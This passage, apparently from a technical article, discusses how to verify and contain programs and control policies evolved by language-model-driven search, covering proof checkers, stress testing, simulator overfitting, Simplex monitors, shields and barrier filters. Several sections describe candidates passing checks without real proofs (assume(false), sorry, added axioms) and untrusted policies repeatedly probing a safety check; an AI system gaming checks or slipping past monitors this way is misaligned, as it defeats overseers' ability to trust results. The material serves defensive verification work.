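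Requiring a proof and then ranking the proven candidates by performance avoids this problem. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) does this for spacecraft controllers. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which a program's supplier includes a proof that the program is safe and the recipient checks the proof before accepting it. Checking is quick even when finding the proof was hard, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, which in an evolutionary search is the language model.

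Their search changes only the numbers in a controller of fixed form and those in a certificate, which makes the controller's guarantee easy to check. In one experiment, they reserved half of the places for survivors for candidates whose certificates passed. Every run then produced new certified designs, whereas no run did without that rule. When the researchers looked for certificates after the runs without the rule, they found them for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers. If this also holds for evolved code, engineers who leave proof until the end may find that the search has produced programs they cannot prove correct.

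A candidate may also pass the checker without a real proof. Bursuc and colleagues look for `assume(false)`, which lets Dafny or Verus prove anything, and for `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. They also stop models from replacing a postcondition with the trivial `ensures true`. In Lean, a candidate could instead assert the result as an axiom, which needs no proof, so Jain and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Checks like these work better than the equivalent checks on ordinary evaluators, because a proof language has relatively few ways to assume something without proving it.

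### Wrong and incomplete specifications

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be too weak or wrong. For the averaging program, an engineer might require the result to lie between the two inputs, but a program that returns *x* also meets that requirement. Another engineer might define the correct answer as `(x + y) / 2` and forget that the specification itself uses 8-bit arithmetic. The solver would then prove the overflowing program correct and reject the one that works, giving 200 and 100 as a counterexample.

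Such errors are common. In random samples of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in nearly a quarter of these cases, the model had proved something other than the intended property. Many of the specifications were translated automatically, so the rate may be lower for ones that engineers write carefully by hand.

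These are the same mistakes that let programs exploit ordinary evaluators. GenProg's repair that returned an empty list would also have been proven correct if the specification had required only an ordered list. But a specification is usually much shorter than the program, so it is easier to review, and engineers can test it too. Bursuc and colleagues keep some unit tests hidden from the model and run them on the finished program. If a proven program fails one, either the test or the specification must be wrong. Engineers can also write a few deliberately faulty programs and see whether the checker accepts any.

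Specifications also omit properties that their writers didn't consider part of correctness. Gorantala and colleagues warn that a language model's errors could make encryption code vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. A proof about the output alone would not rule out this vulnerability or slow code, which was the most common fault among Gallego's overfitted kernels.

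### Compilers, rounding and time limits

Every proof also assumes that its checker is correct. *Goedel-Code-Prover* argues for Lean because its kernel is small and well audited, whereas Dafny and Verus rely on a complex solver. A proof about source code also applies to the running program only if every compiler step preserves the code's meaning, any library functions do what the proof assumes, and the chip works as documented. Code that Gorantala and colleagues evolve for TPUs goes through hundreds of these compiler steps. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, can remove the need to trust the compiler steps, but Yao notes that such projects have taken a great deal of expert work.

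Floating-point arithmetic is a particular problem for equivalence proofs because computers round after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast GPU kernels are often fast because they reorder sums, and a check for exact equality would reject them. Engineers would instead have to prove that the difference stays within a tolerance on every permitted input, which means tracking the worst possible rounding error through the whole program.

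Jain and colleagues partly avoid the problem by checking certificates with exact fractions. For their hardest task, they used faster floating-point checks during the search and then rechecked each winner exactly. But the controller still runs in floating-point arithmetic, and their theorems about it assume a limit on the rounding error instead of proving one.

Finally, a solver may run out of time without finding either a proof or a counterexample. If the evaluator counts this as a pass, selection will favour programs that are hard to analyse, including wrong ones. Counting it as a failure is safer, because although the search will lose some correct programs, the solver will be able to handle those that survive. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how to reduce such losses by measuring which parts of a proof take the verifier longest and restructuring them. It also finds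 that proving each part separately isn't enough, because the whole program must still pass under Dafny's normal settings.

The checking time is often manageable. At ten seconds each, checking 6,000 candidates takes about 17 hours on one machine, and the evaluator can save much of that time by running the stored counterexamples first. A more common obstacle is that the full specification is too hard to write or to prove. Engineers can still prove only the property whose violation would be catastrophic. For the clean-up routine, that property could be never deleting a record unless a second copy exists. The routine could still be slow or leave behind files it should have removed, but engineers can repair those failures.

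## Testing evolved policies that act over time

Engineers can test a GPU kernel or an averaging function one input at a time, but they have to test a policy over whole episodes, because a series of individually sensible actions can still end in a collision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of events that led to a near-collision in a simulation of TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilots flew closer together by following the instructions. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again in the few seconds the pilots needed to respond. At the third crossing, 40 seconds into the encounter, the aircraft nearly collided.

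Small errors can also build up. If a machine is unstable and each step enlarges a deviation by 2%, the deviation grows 2.7-fold in 50 steps and about 20,000-fold in 500. A good policy corrects deviations early, but testing decisions one at a time can't show whether a policy does this. Differences between a simulator and the real machine can grow in the same way.

A test case for a policy is a starting state plus everything that happens to the machine it controls during the episode, such as gusts of wind and sensor errors. The number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length, so engineers can run only a tiny share of them.

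### How the score treats a rare crash

Each Moon lander in *Code Evolution for Control* is a short Python program, and its score is its mean total over ten episodes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_{10}}{10}, \qquad G_k = r_{k,0} + r_{k,1} + \dots + r_{k,T_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is the lander's total reward for episode *k*, $r_{k,t}$ is the reward for the action it takes at step *t* of that episode, and $T_k$ is the episode's last step.

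The researchers ran three evolutionary methods five times each, then did a longer run of the best one. They compared the results with those of a neural network trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method.

| Method | Language-model calls | Mean total | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | About 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| FunSearch | About 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EvoEngineer | About 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
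| EvoEngineer, longer run | About 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO neural network | None | 214 | 60% |

EvoEngineer probably did better than the other two evolutionary methods because its prompts described how earlier landers had failed. The mean scores suggest that its final lander was less reliable than the neural network on safety-critical measures, although the study presents it as more reliable. An episode counts as a success if it scores at least 200 points. If 70% of the evolved lander's episodes succeeded, the other 30% averaged at most 12 points, so many of them were probably crashes. If the neural network's successes averaged 240 points, its other episodes averaged 175, so most of those were probably safe landings that scored slightly under 200. The study gives no spread for the 70% figure, and if it comes from ten episodes, the evolved lander's lead is only one landing.

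Because a mean can favour a lander that occasionally crashes, a search could instead rank landers by their worst episode, or by the average of the worst few percent, which statisticians call conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose three imaginary landers each fly 100 episodes:

| Lander | Episode totals | Mean | Average of worst five | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 210 every time | 210 | 210 | 210 |
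| Fast | 260 in 99 episodes, −100 in one crash | 256.4 | 188 | −100 |
| Rough | 250 in 95 episodes, 150 in five hard landings | 245 | 150 | 150 |

The fast lander has the best mean score, although it destroys one spacecraft in 100. The steady lander has the best average over its five worst episodes, but the fast lander still scores higher on that measure than the rough lander, which never crashes. The fast lander ranks last only when the landers are compared by their single worst episode.

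However, a worst-case score depends on a single episode. The fast lander has a 90% chance of completing a ten-episode test without crashing, and its worst total is then 260, the best of the three. A policy's worst total also can't rise as it flies more episodes, so the search has to test every policy on the same number of episodes.

CVaR uses more episodes than the minimum does, but still few. *Return Capping* (2025) criticises training methods that use CVaR for discarding most of their episodes. CVaR over the worst 5% of 200 episodes, for example, uses only ten. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that such methods learn nothing from successful episodes. In an evolutionary search, two landers with equally bad worst episodes would tie even if one did far better in the others. Some program searches use CVaR anyway, including *CVaR-RMD* (2026) and Karimi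 and colleagues' search for GPU admission rules.

If a crash is unacceptable, the search should first compare how often policies crash. It can then break ties by CVaR, and any remaining ties by the mean.

### Controllers that relied on simulator errors

Policies are usually scored in a simulator, because crashing real machines thousands of times is too expensive. They can exploit the simulator's errors, as programs exploit flaws in other evaluators. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux measured this with a four-legged robot in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013). Two numbers determined how the robot walked, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten searches, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but 411 on the real robot.

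The researchers then mapped the scores by running 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator's map had four high-scoring regions, while the robot's seemed to have only one. Most of the difference came from feet that slipped unrealistically and from unstable gaits, in which small modelling errors grow quickly. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in the simulator and on the robot.

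Mouret and colleagues therefore had the search learn where the simulator was accurate. Every 20 generations, they tested one gait on the real robot. A simple statistical model used these trials to predict, from a gait's simulated motion, how closely the real motion would match. The search favoured gaits that combined a long simulated distance with a good predicted match. With only about ten trials on the robot, this method produced better real gaits than any other method in the study. It missed the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres, but the gaits it found went about as far in reality as in simulation.

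Another remedy is to vary the simulator so that a policy can't rely on one particular error in it. In 1997, Nick Jakobi proposed hiding badly modelled effects behind random noise. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for deciding what to vary or by how much.

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) evolved neural networks to control swarms of 20 small robots on five tasks, with noise in the simulator and random starting positions. The swarms did well in simulation, but despite the noise and random starting positions, on real robots they did barely better than robots that moved at random. One likely reason is that the simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while the real ones got stuck.

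The random controller did about as well in reality as in simulation, so the simulator was fairly accurate. This suggests that the evolved controllers lost performance because the search had overfitted them to the simulator's remaining errors. A method called Chocolate, which can only combine ready-made behaviours such as stopping or heading for a light, lost much less performance with the same simulator. Engineers could similarly restrict evolved programs to calling tested routines. The study didn't include programs written by language models, so it is uncertain whether such programs would transfer to reality better than neural networks.

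Other controllers transferred to real robots more successfully. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) reports that controllers evolved in simulation with noise generally worked on real boats, even though some boats' speeds differed from the simulated speed by up to 20%. Behaviors that did not work on the real boats included circling to hold position.

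More recent evidence comes mainly from neural networks. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a walking robot whose designers found that varying the simulated physics wasn't enough. They first had to improve their model of the motors and then vary only what remained uncertain. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied five conditions for robots that handle objects. Changing the camera position and table height helped more than changing the lighting, background or clutter, and varying all five together worked best. Engineers therefore still need measurements from the real machine to know which variations matter.

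*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the developers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. The flights revealed several performance problems and helped the developers correct their simulations.

### Searching for likely crashes

ACAS X resembles an evolved policy in that a computer optimised it. It doesn't follow hand-written rules, but looks up the cost of each possible instruction in a table that an algorithm has calculated. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes with adaptive stress testing, which treats the surroundings as an opponent. At each step, a search algorithm chooses how the pilots fly when they have no instructions to follow. It tries to maximise

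$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the pilots' behaviour $x_t$ in situation $s_t$, $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance guides the search before it has found any near collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the near collision with the highest total is the most likely one. Without that term, the search could simply have the pilots fly at each other.

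A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, whereas random simulation found none in the same computing time. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation, a fault the developers already knew about.

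Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with its baseline, TCAS. Searching from 2,700 starting points, they found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39. ACAS X is safer overall, but in some encounters it waited too long before giving instructions. All 28 near collisions with ACAS X would be very rare in practice. The search may have missed near collisions from starting points where it found none.

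In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor of failure using the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy under test. These versions fail more often than the final one, but usually in related ways. The tester draws many starting states at random, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

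For a simulated racing car, the tester needed about 5 episodes to find a crash, while random testing needed about 1,000. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the tester needed 33 episodes to find a fall, while random testing needed 110,000. These are medians over five policies, and the median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Training the humanoid had taken about 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing it fall once.

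Uesato and colleagues also used directed tests to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With directed tests, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

This method should suit evolutionary search, because the database already contains many weaker ancestors of the final program. But if a late edit introduces a new kind of fault, the ancestors' failures won't help find it.

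Simpler methods can work too. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested a neural-network Moon lander that failed in 164 of 100,000 random episodes. Random testing took an average of 533 episodes to find a failure. Their method, which starts with the hardest cases (for the lander, those with the strongest initial push) and spreads its tests evenly, took 70. Four other published methods took between 567 and 836, no better than random testing. Three of them rely on rewards, which give little guidance when a policy nearly always does well. However, on a task where a car has to climb a hill, one of these methods took 96 episodes, compared with 444 for Lin and colleagues' method.

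In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. By the rule of three, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.15%. After 1,000 episodes of training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes, but the collisions were very similar.

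A second method repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but the errors were more varied and much more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so Warner and colleagues blame the planner only for the other five. They assumed a distribution of sensor errors rather than measuring it, so their results don't show how often such collisions would happen on the road.

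In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) also overcame the lack of variety, by training a population of attackers to score in different ways. They used the attackers to test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a hockey video game, and found six exploits in one experiment.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

A directed search makes a policy fail more often than it would in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if an episode with conditions *x* ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of those conditions in real use and *q*(*x*) is their density in the tests, the failure rate is

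$$P = \int c(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int c(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The second integral is an average over conditions drawn from *q*, so the tester can estimate it from *n* test episodes:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i)$$

This is right on average as long as the tests can produce every kind of failure that can happen in real use.

Suppose strong gusts occur in one landing in 1,000, and a lander crashes in a fifth of those landings but never in calm air. Its failure rate is 0.0002. Random testing would need about 500,000 episodes to estimate this rate with a typical error of 10%, according to a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). The tester instead runs 1,000 episodes and puts strong gusts in half of them. Each gusty episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and about 100 of them end in a crash,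 so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002. The typical error is still about 10%, with 1/500 as many episodes.

Suppose the lander also crashes in one calm landing in 5,000, which doubles its true failure rate to 0.0004. The test includes only 500 calm episodes, so there is a 90% chance that none of them ends in a crash. In that case the estimate stays at about 0.0002, half the true rate, and the results show no sign of a problem. If one calm episode does end in a crash, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 0.0022, more than five times the true rate. Over many repeated tests the estimates average to the true rate, but a single estimate is almost never close to it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns of the same problem.

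Uesato and colleagues choose *q* to keep the error small. If the policy fails from starting state *x* with probability *f*(*x*), the variance of the estimate depends on

$$\int \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

which is smallest when *q* is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$. They don't know *f*, so they use their predictor in its place. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the racing car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

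These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate must cover every kind of failure. If the predictor underestimates how likely one kind is, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

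The estimate also depends on *p*. If strong gusts are twice as common as the tester assumed, their true contribution is twice the estimate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes models of *p* built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States.

### Proving that a policy stays safe

A proof about a policy has to include the machine and its surroundings, because they form a closed loop with the policy. Each action changes the machine's state, and the new state determines the next action. Suppose that in each second, a policy removes a tenth of a lander's sideways distance *x* from the centre of the pad, and wind then shifts the craft by up to 0.1 metres:

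$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

The craft starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and crashes if it gets more than 1.2 metres away.

One way to prove that a machine controlled by an evolved policy won't crash is to calculate its reachable states, meaning every state it could be in after each step. For example, an engineer might calculate that the machine will be within 0.55 metres of a reference point after one second and within 0.595 metres after two. If none of the reachable states is a crash, the machine is safe for as many steps as the engineer has calculated. For more complex machines, the engineer has to use sets that include some states the machine can't reach. These extra states can build up with each step until the sets include a crash that can't happen.

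A barrier function covers episodes of any length by separating the safe states from the unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

1. It is zero or less in every starting state.
2. It is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. If it is zero or less now, it will still be zero or less after the next step, whatever the wind does.

For the lander, *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 1 works. It meets the first two conditions because the craft starts within 0.5 metres and is unsafe only beyond 1.2. It meets the third because a craft within 1 metre of the centre can get no further than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 metre away. Engineers can also use barrier functions to block unsafe actions while a policy is running.

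A Lyapunov function can show that the craft approaches the centre. It is zero at the centre, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Without wind, *V*(*x*) = *x*² works because each step multiplies it by 0.81. With wind, *V* is certain to fall only while the craft is more than 1 metre from the centre, so we can prove that the craft returns to within about a metre, but not that it reaches the centre.

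Such functions are difficult to find for realistic machines. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) relaxes the problem by building several functions, one after another, that together prove safety.

### What readable code makes easier

The best lander in *Code Evolution for Control* has 59 lines, while the neural network has about 10,000 parameters. The program uses fixed thresholds and treats high, middle and low altitudes separately. Each path through it is a short list of comparisons ending in an action, which a solver can translate exactly. The study describes the program as verifiable but doesn't attempt a proof.

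A person can also find possible faults by reading the code. In simplified form, the part for high altitudes begins like this:

```
if fall_speed > 1.0: return main_engine
if tilt > 0.05: return right_engine
```

If the craft is on its side and falling fast, the program fires the main engine, which pushes the craft sideways. The program doesn't reach the line that corrects the tilt until the fall slows. The study prints only an excerpt, and the full program has extra cases that may prevent this, but an engineer can tell from the excerpt that a fast, sideways fall should be tested.

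Even if a policy's code is readable, a proof about the lander still needs equations for its engines, its legs and its contact with the ground. The number of variables is another obstacle. A method that divides each variable into 100 steps needs 10 billion cells for five variables and 10¹⁶ for the lander's eight. The designers of ACAS X used a grid to calculate its table, and they described vertical encounters with only five variables to keep the calculation manageable.

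Barrier and Lyapunov functions don't need a grid, but they also get harder to find as variables are added. If the search uses degree-six polynomials, a function of eight variables has 3,003 coefficients. Lin and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid whose starting state has 47 variables, for which the polynomial would have about 23 million coefficients. Lee and colleagues note that proofs about complex systems often cover only a simplified model or part of the system.

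Proofs about single decisions are more practical. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes neural networks that compress the ACAS X table. A verification tool can check that such a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. The check covers every such input, but it can't rule out a series of instructions like the one that led to three altitude crossings with TCAS.

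## Run-time checks and fallbacks around an evolved component

Tests and proofs reduce the chance that an evolved program is wrong. Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer does little harm, for example by letting the program make only decisions that can't be dangerous.

### A function that can only rank machines

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and those processors are then stranded because no further job fits. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for placing jobs. For a given job and machine, let *c* be the processing power the job needs as a fraction of what the machine has free, and *m* the same fraction for memory. The evolved function gives the machine the score

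$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The sum *c* + *m* is small when the machine has plenty of room. The two ratios add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function prefers machines where the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores −3, and one with 8 cores and 128 GB free scores −4.875. Borg picks the first, which saves the second machine's memory for a job that needs it.

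Borg finds the available machines that can run a job before it calls the evolved function to rank them. A bad ranking could therefore waste capacity or delay jobs, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without enough memory. The function could still crash, because the published formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory. Borg therefore also needs a rule for handling errors.

The search scored candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, using past records of jobs and capacity. The researchers then tested the best candidate on recent records that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing function, so Google installed it on all its machines, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Measurements taken after installation agreed with the simulator's results.

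Novikov and colleagues preferred this function to a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. For example, an engineer can easily see the division by zero in the formula but would struggle to find it in a network's parameters.

AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing up matrix multiplications is similarly limited. It sets only the size of the pieces, so a bad size slows the calculation without changing the result.

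### Switching while recovery is still possible

A program that drives a car has to control the steering and brakes, so its decisions can't be harmless. For machines like this, engineers can use the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- A high-performance controller runs the machine in normal operation, although nobody has shown that it is safe. This could be an evolved program.
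- A safe controller is the fallback, which may do no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- A monitor watches the machine and decides which controller to use.

As Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor only needs to check whether a command would leave the machine in a recoverable state. If it would, the monitor allows the command, whether or not the command is correct.

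Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the fallback can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the untrusted controller might accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car could have travelled another 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 m/s. For speed *v*, acceleration *a*, braking *b* and check interval Δ, the distance needed is

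$$v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b} = 2.01 + 40.80 \approx 42.8 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must therefore switch by the time the obstacle is about 42.8 metres away. With a limit of 40 metres, it would not switch at 40.1 metres. At the next check the car could be 38.1 metres from the obstacle, and it would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s even with full braking.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex software written for the 777, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied Simplex to other flight controls and to spacecraft.

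For more complicated machines, engineers can use Lyapunov functions to find states from which the fallback is certain to recover. These states are usually only some of the recoverable ones, so the monitor may take over earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by letting the monitor choose among several fallbacks depending on the situation. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

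The evolved program must not be able to damage the monitor or the fallback. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural-network controller on Linux in one virtual machine, and put the monitor, the fallback, and the code for the sensors and motors in another. The two virtual machines shared a chip, but a small supervising program kept their memory and processor time separate. The monitor could also switch to the fallback when the network's output came too late. In tests with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures caused by the network.

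### Shields and barrier filters

Unlike Simplex, which replaces the whole controller, a shield replaces individual actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that rejects or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. For example, a shield on a Moon lander could forbid turning off the main engine when the craft is falling so fast that only full thrust can stop it.

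*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each situation, then hides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. In a small simulated world with a slippery floor and pools of lava, shielded policies with limits of 1% and 0.1% earned a reasonable reward and rarely broke the safety rule. An unshielded policy also earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

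*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields can lower rewards where risky behaviour is rewarded. In three of the test environments, updating a shield also lowered rewards until the policy adapted.

If commands are continuous numbers, such as speeds or forces, engineers can use a barrier filter. It relies on a margin *h* that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the reverse of the sign used earlier for proofs. At each step, the filter finds the command *u* closest to the policy's command that satisfies

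$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

This means the margin can't shrink faster than *α* times its current size. If *h* is a robot's distance from a wall and *α* is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but only 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres. It slows down as it gets closer, so it never reaches the wall.

This works only if the robot can slow down as quickly as the filter requires. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, simulated a robot moving among ten fixed obstacles, with acceleration and braking limited to 5 m/s². Each setting had 100 trials, and the filter used a version of the rule that accounts for the robot's momentum.

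| *α* | Collisions, top speed 1 m/s | Collisions, top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 74% |

With a large *α*, the robot may approach quickly and then need to brake harder than it can. A small *α* prevents this but makes the robot overcautious near obstacles. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%. Kim also tested robots that could stop instantly, and on these a crude check of the next position prevented every collision. A successful demonstration on such a robot is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on a car.

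Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a barrier filter to a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm had to complete tasks without disturbing a nearby object, which moved in most of the simulations. The filter cut the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed the object from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success changed little, from 62.9% to 61.4%, and the share of episodes in which the arm completed the task without disturbing the object rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a real arm, the filter reduced contact with the object from 11 of 16 episodes to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

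In separate simulations with stationary objects, the filter raised the share of episodes that were safe but unfinished from 1.5% to 21.9%. The arm still finished about as many tasks as before, because most of the increase came from episodes in which it would otherwise have failed and disturbed the object.

A safety filter that changes each command as little as possible can interfere more than necessary in total, because a small correction now may require many more later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2026) describes a filter that estimates those later corrections. In a collision-avoidance simulation, this filter needed about half as much total correction and still met the safety limits.

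Engineers must also decide whether to leave the filter on while the search scores policies. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained with only a filter did much worse without it, while policies whose training also rewarded safe commands could still reach their goal. An evolutionary search would probably also produce policies that depend on the filter, because a mistake that the filter corrects may not lower the score. Subtracting points for each correction would restore some selection against such mistakes.

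### Repeated attempts to pass a check

A search may produce a new best policy every week. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when engineers can install each new policy without repeating the whole safety argument.

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and the policy may propose another action after each rejection. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts an unsafe action is 40% within 10 unsafe proposals and 92% within 50. Scoring policies with the check in place makes this worse, because selection then favours policies whose unsafe actions pass it.

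Wan and colleagues calculate the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal. The chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal is then no higher than the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. This holds for any policy, even a hostile one, as long as the policy cannot bypass the check.

### Checking the output of ordinary code

Ordinary code is often easier to protect, because a system can check the finished answer before using it. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct, with a slow but proven one as the fallback:

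```
result = fast_sort(copy_of_input)   # with a time limit
if result is on time and in order:
    return result
return slow_sort(input)
```

The fast program can rearrange items only through a small verified routine that never adds, changes or removes one, so returning an empty list, as GenProg did, would fail. If the checks and the slow program are correct and the fast program can't interfere with them, the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

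The time limit must leave enough time for the check and the fallback. If a database needs a schedule within 100 milliseconds, and the check takes 5 and the baseline used as the fallback takes up to 10, the evolved scheduler can have at most 85. A memory limit is just as useful. The faulty policy that kept every token in the cache would have exceeded the limit, and the operating system could have stopped it before it took memory from other programs. The evolved program has to run in its own process for this to work.

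Some answers are much easier to check than to calculate. To check whether *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, a program can pick a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 checks less than once in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 checks take about 1.5% as many multiplications as the standard method of calculating the product. With floating-point numbers, the comparison needs a tolerance, which may let small errors through.

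An answer can pass a validity check and still be poor. If the baseline is fast enough, the system can run it alongside the evolved program and use the better result. A load balancer, for example, can compare the load on the busiest GPU in each plan. The chosen plan is then never worse than the baseline's by that measure, though the system loses any time the evolved program would have saved. This doesn't work for a policy that controls a machine, because the machine can carry out only one of the two actions.

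Returning to the baseline helps only if the evolved program hasn't already done something irreversible. The program should therefore work on a copy, and the system should release the result only after checking it.

### Running several versions and taking a vote

Engineers can also take a majority vote among several separately written programs, which is called N-version programming. In the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

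Each program passed 200 acceptance tests, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of a further million tests. But on 1,255 of those million tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

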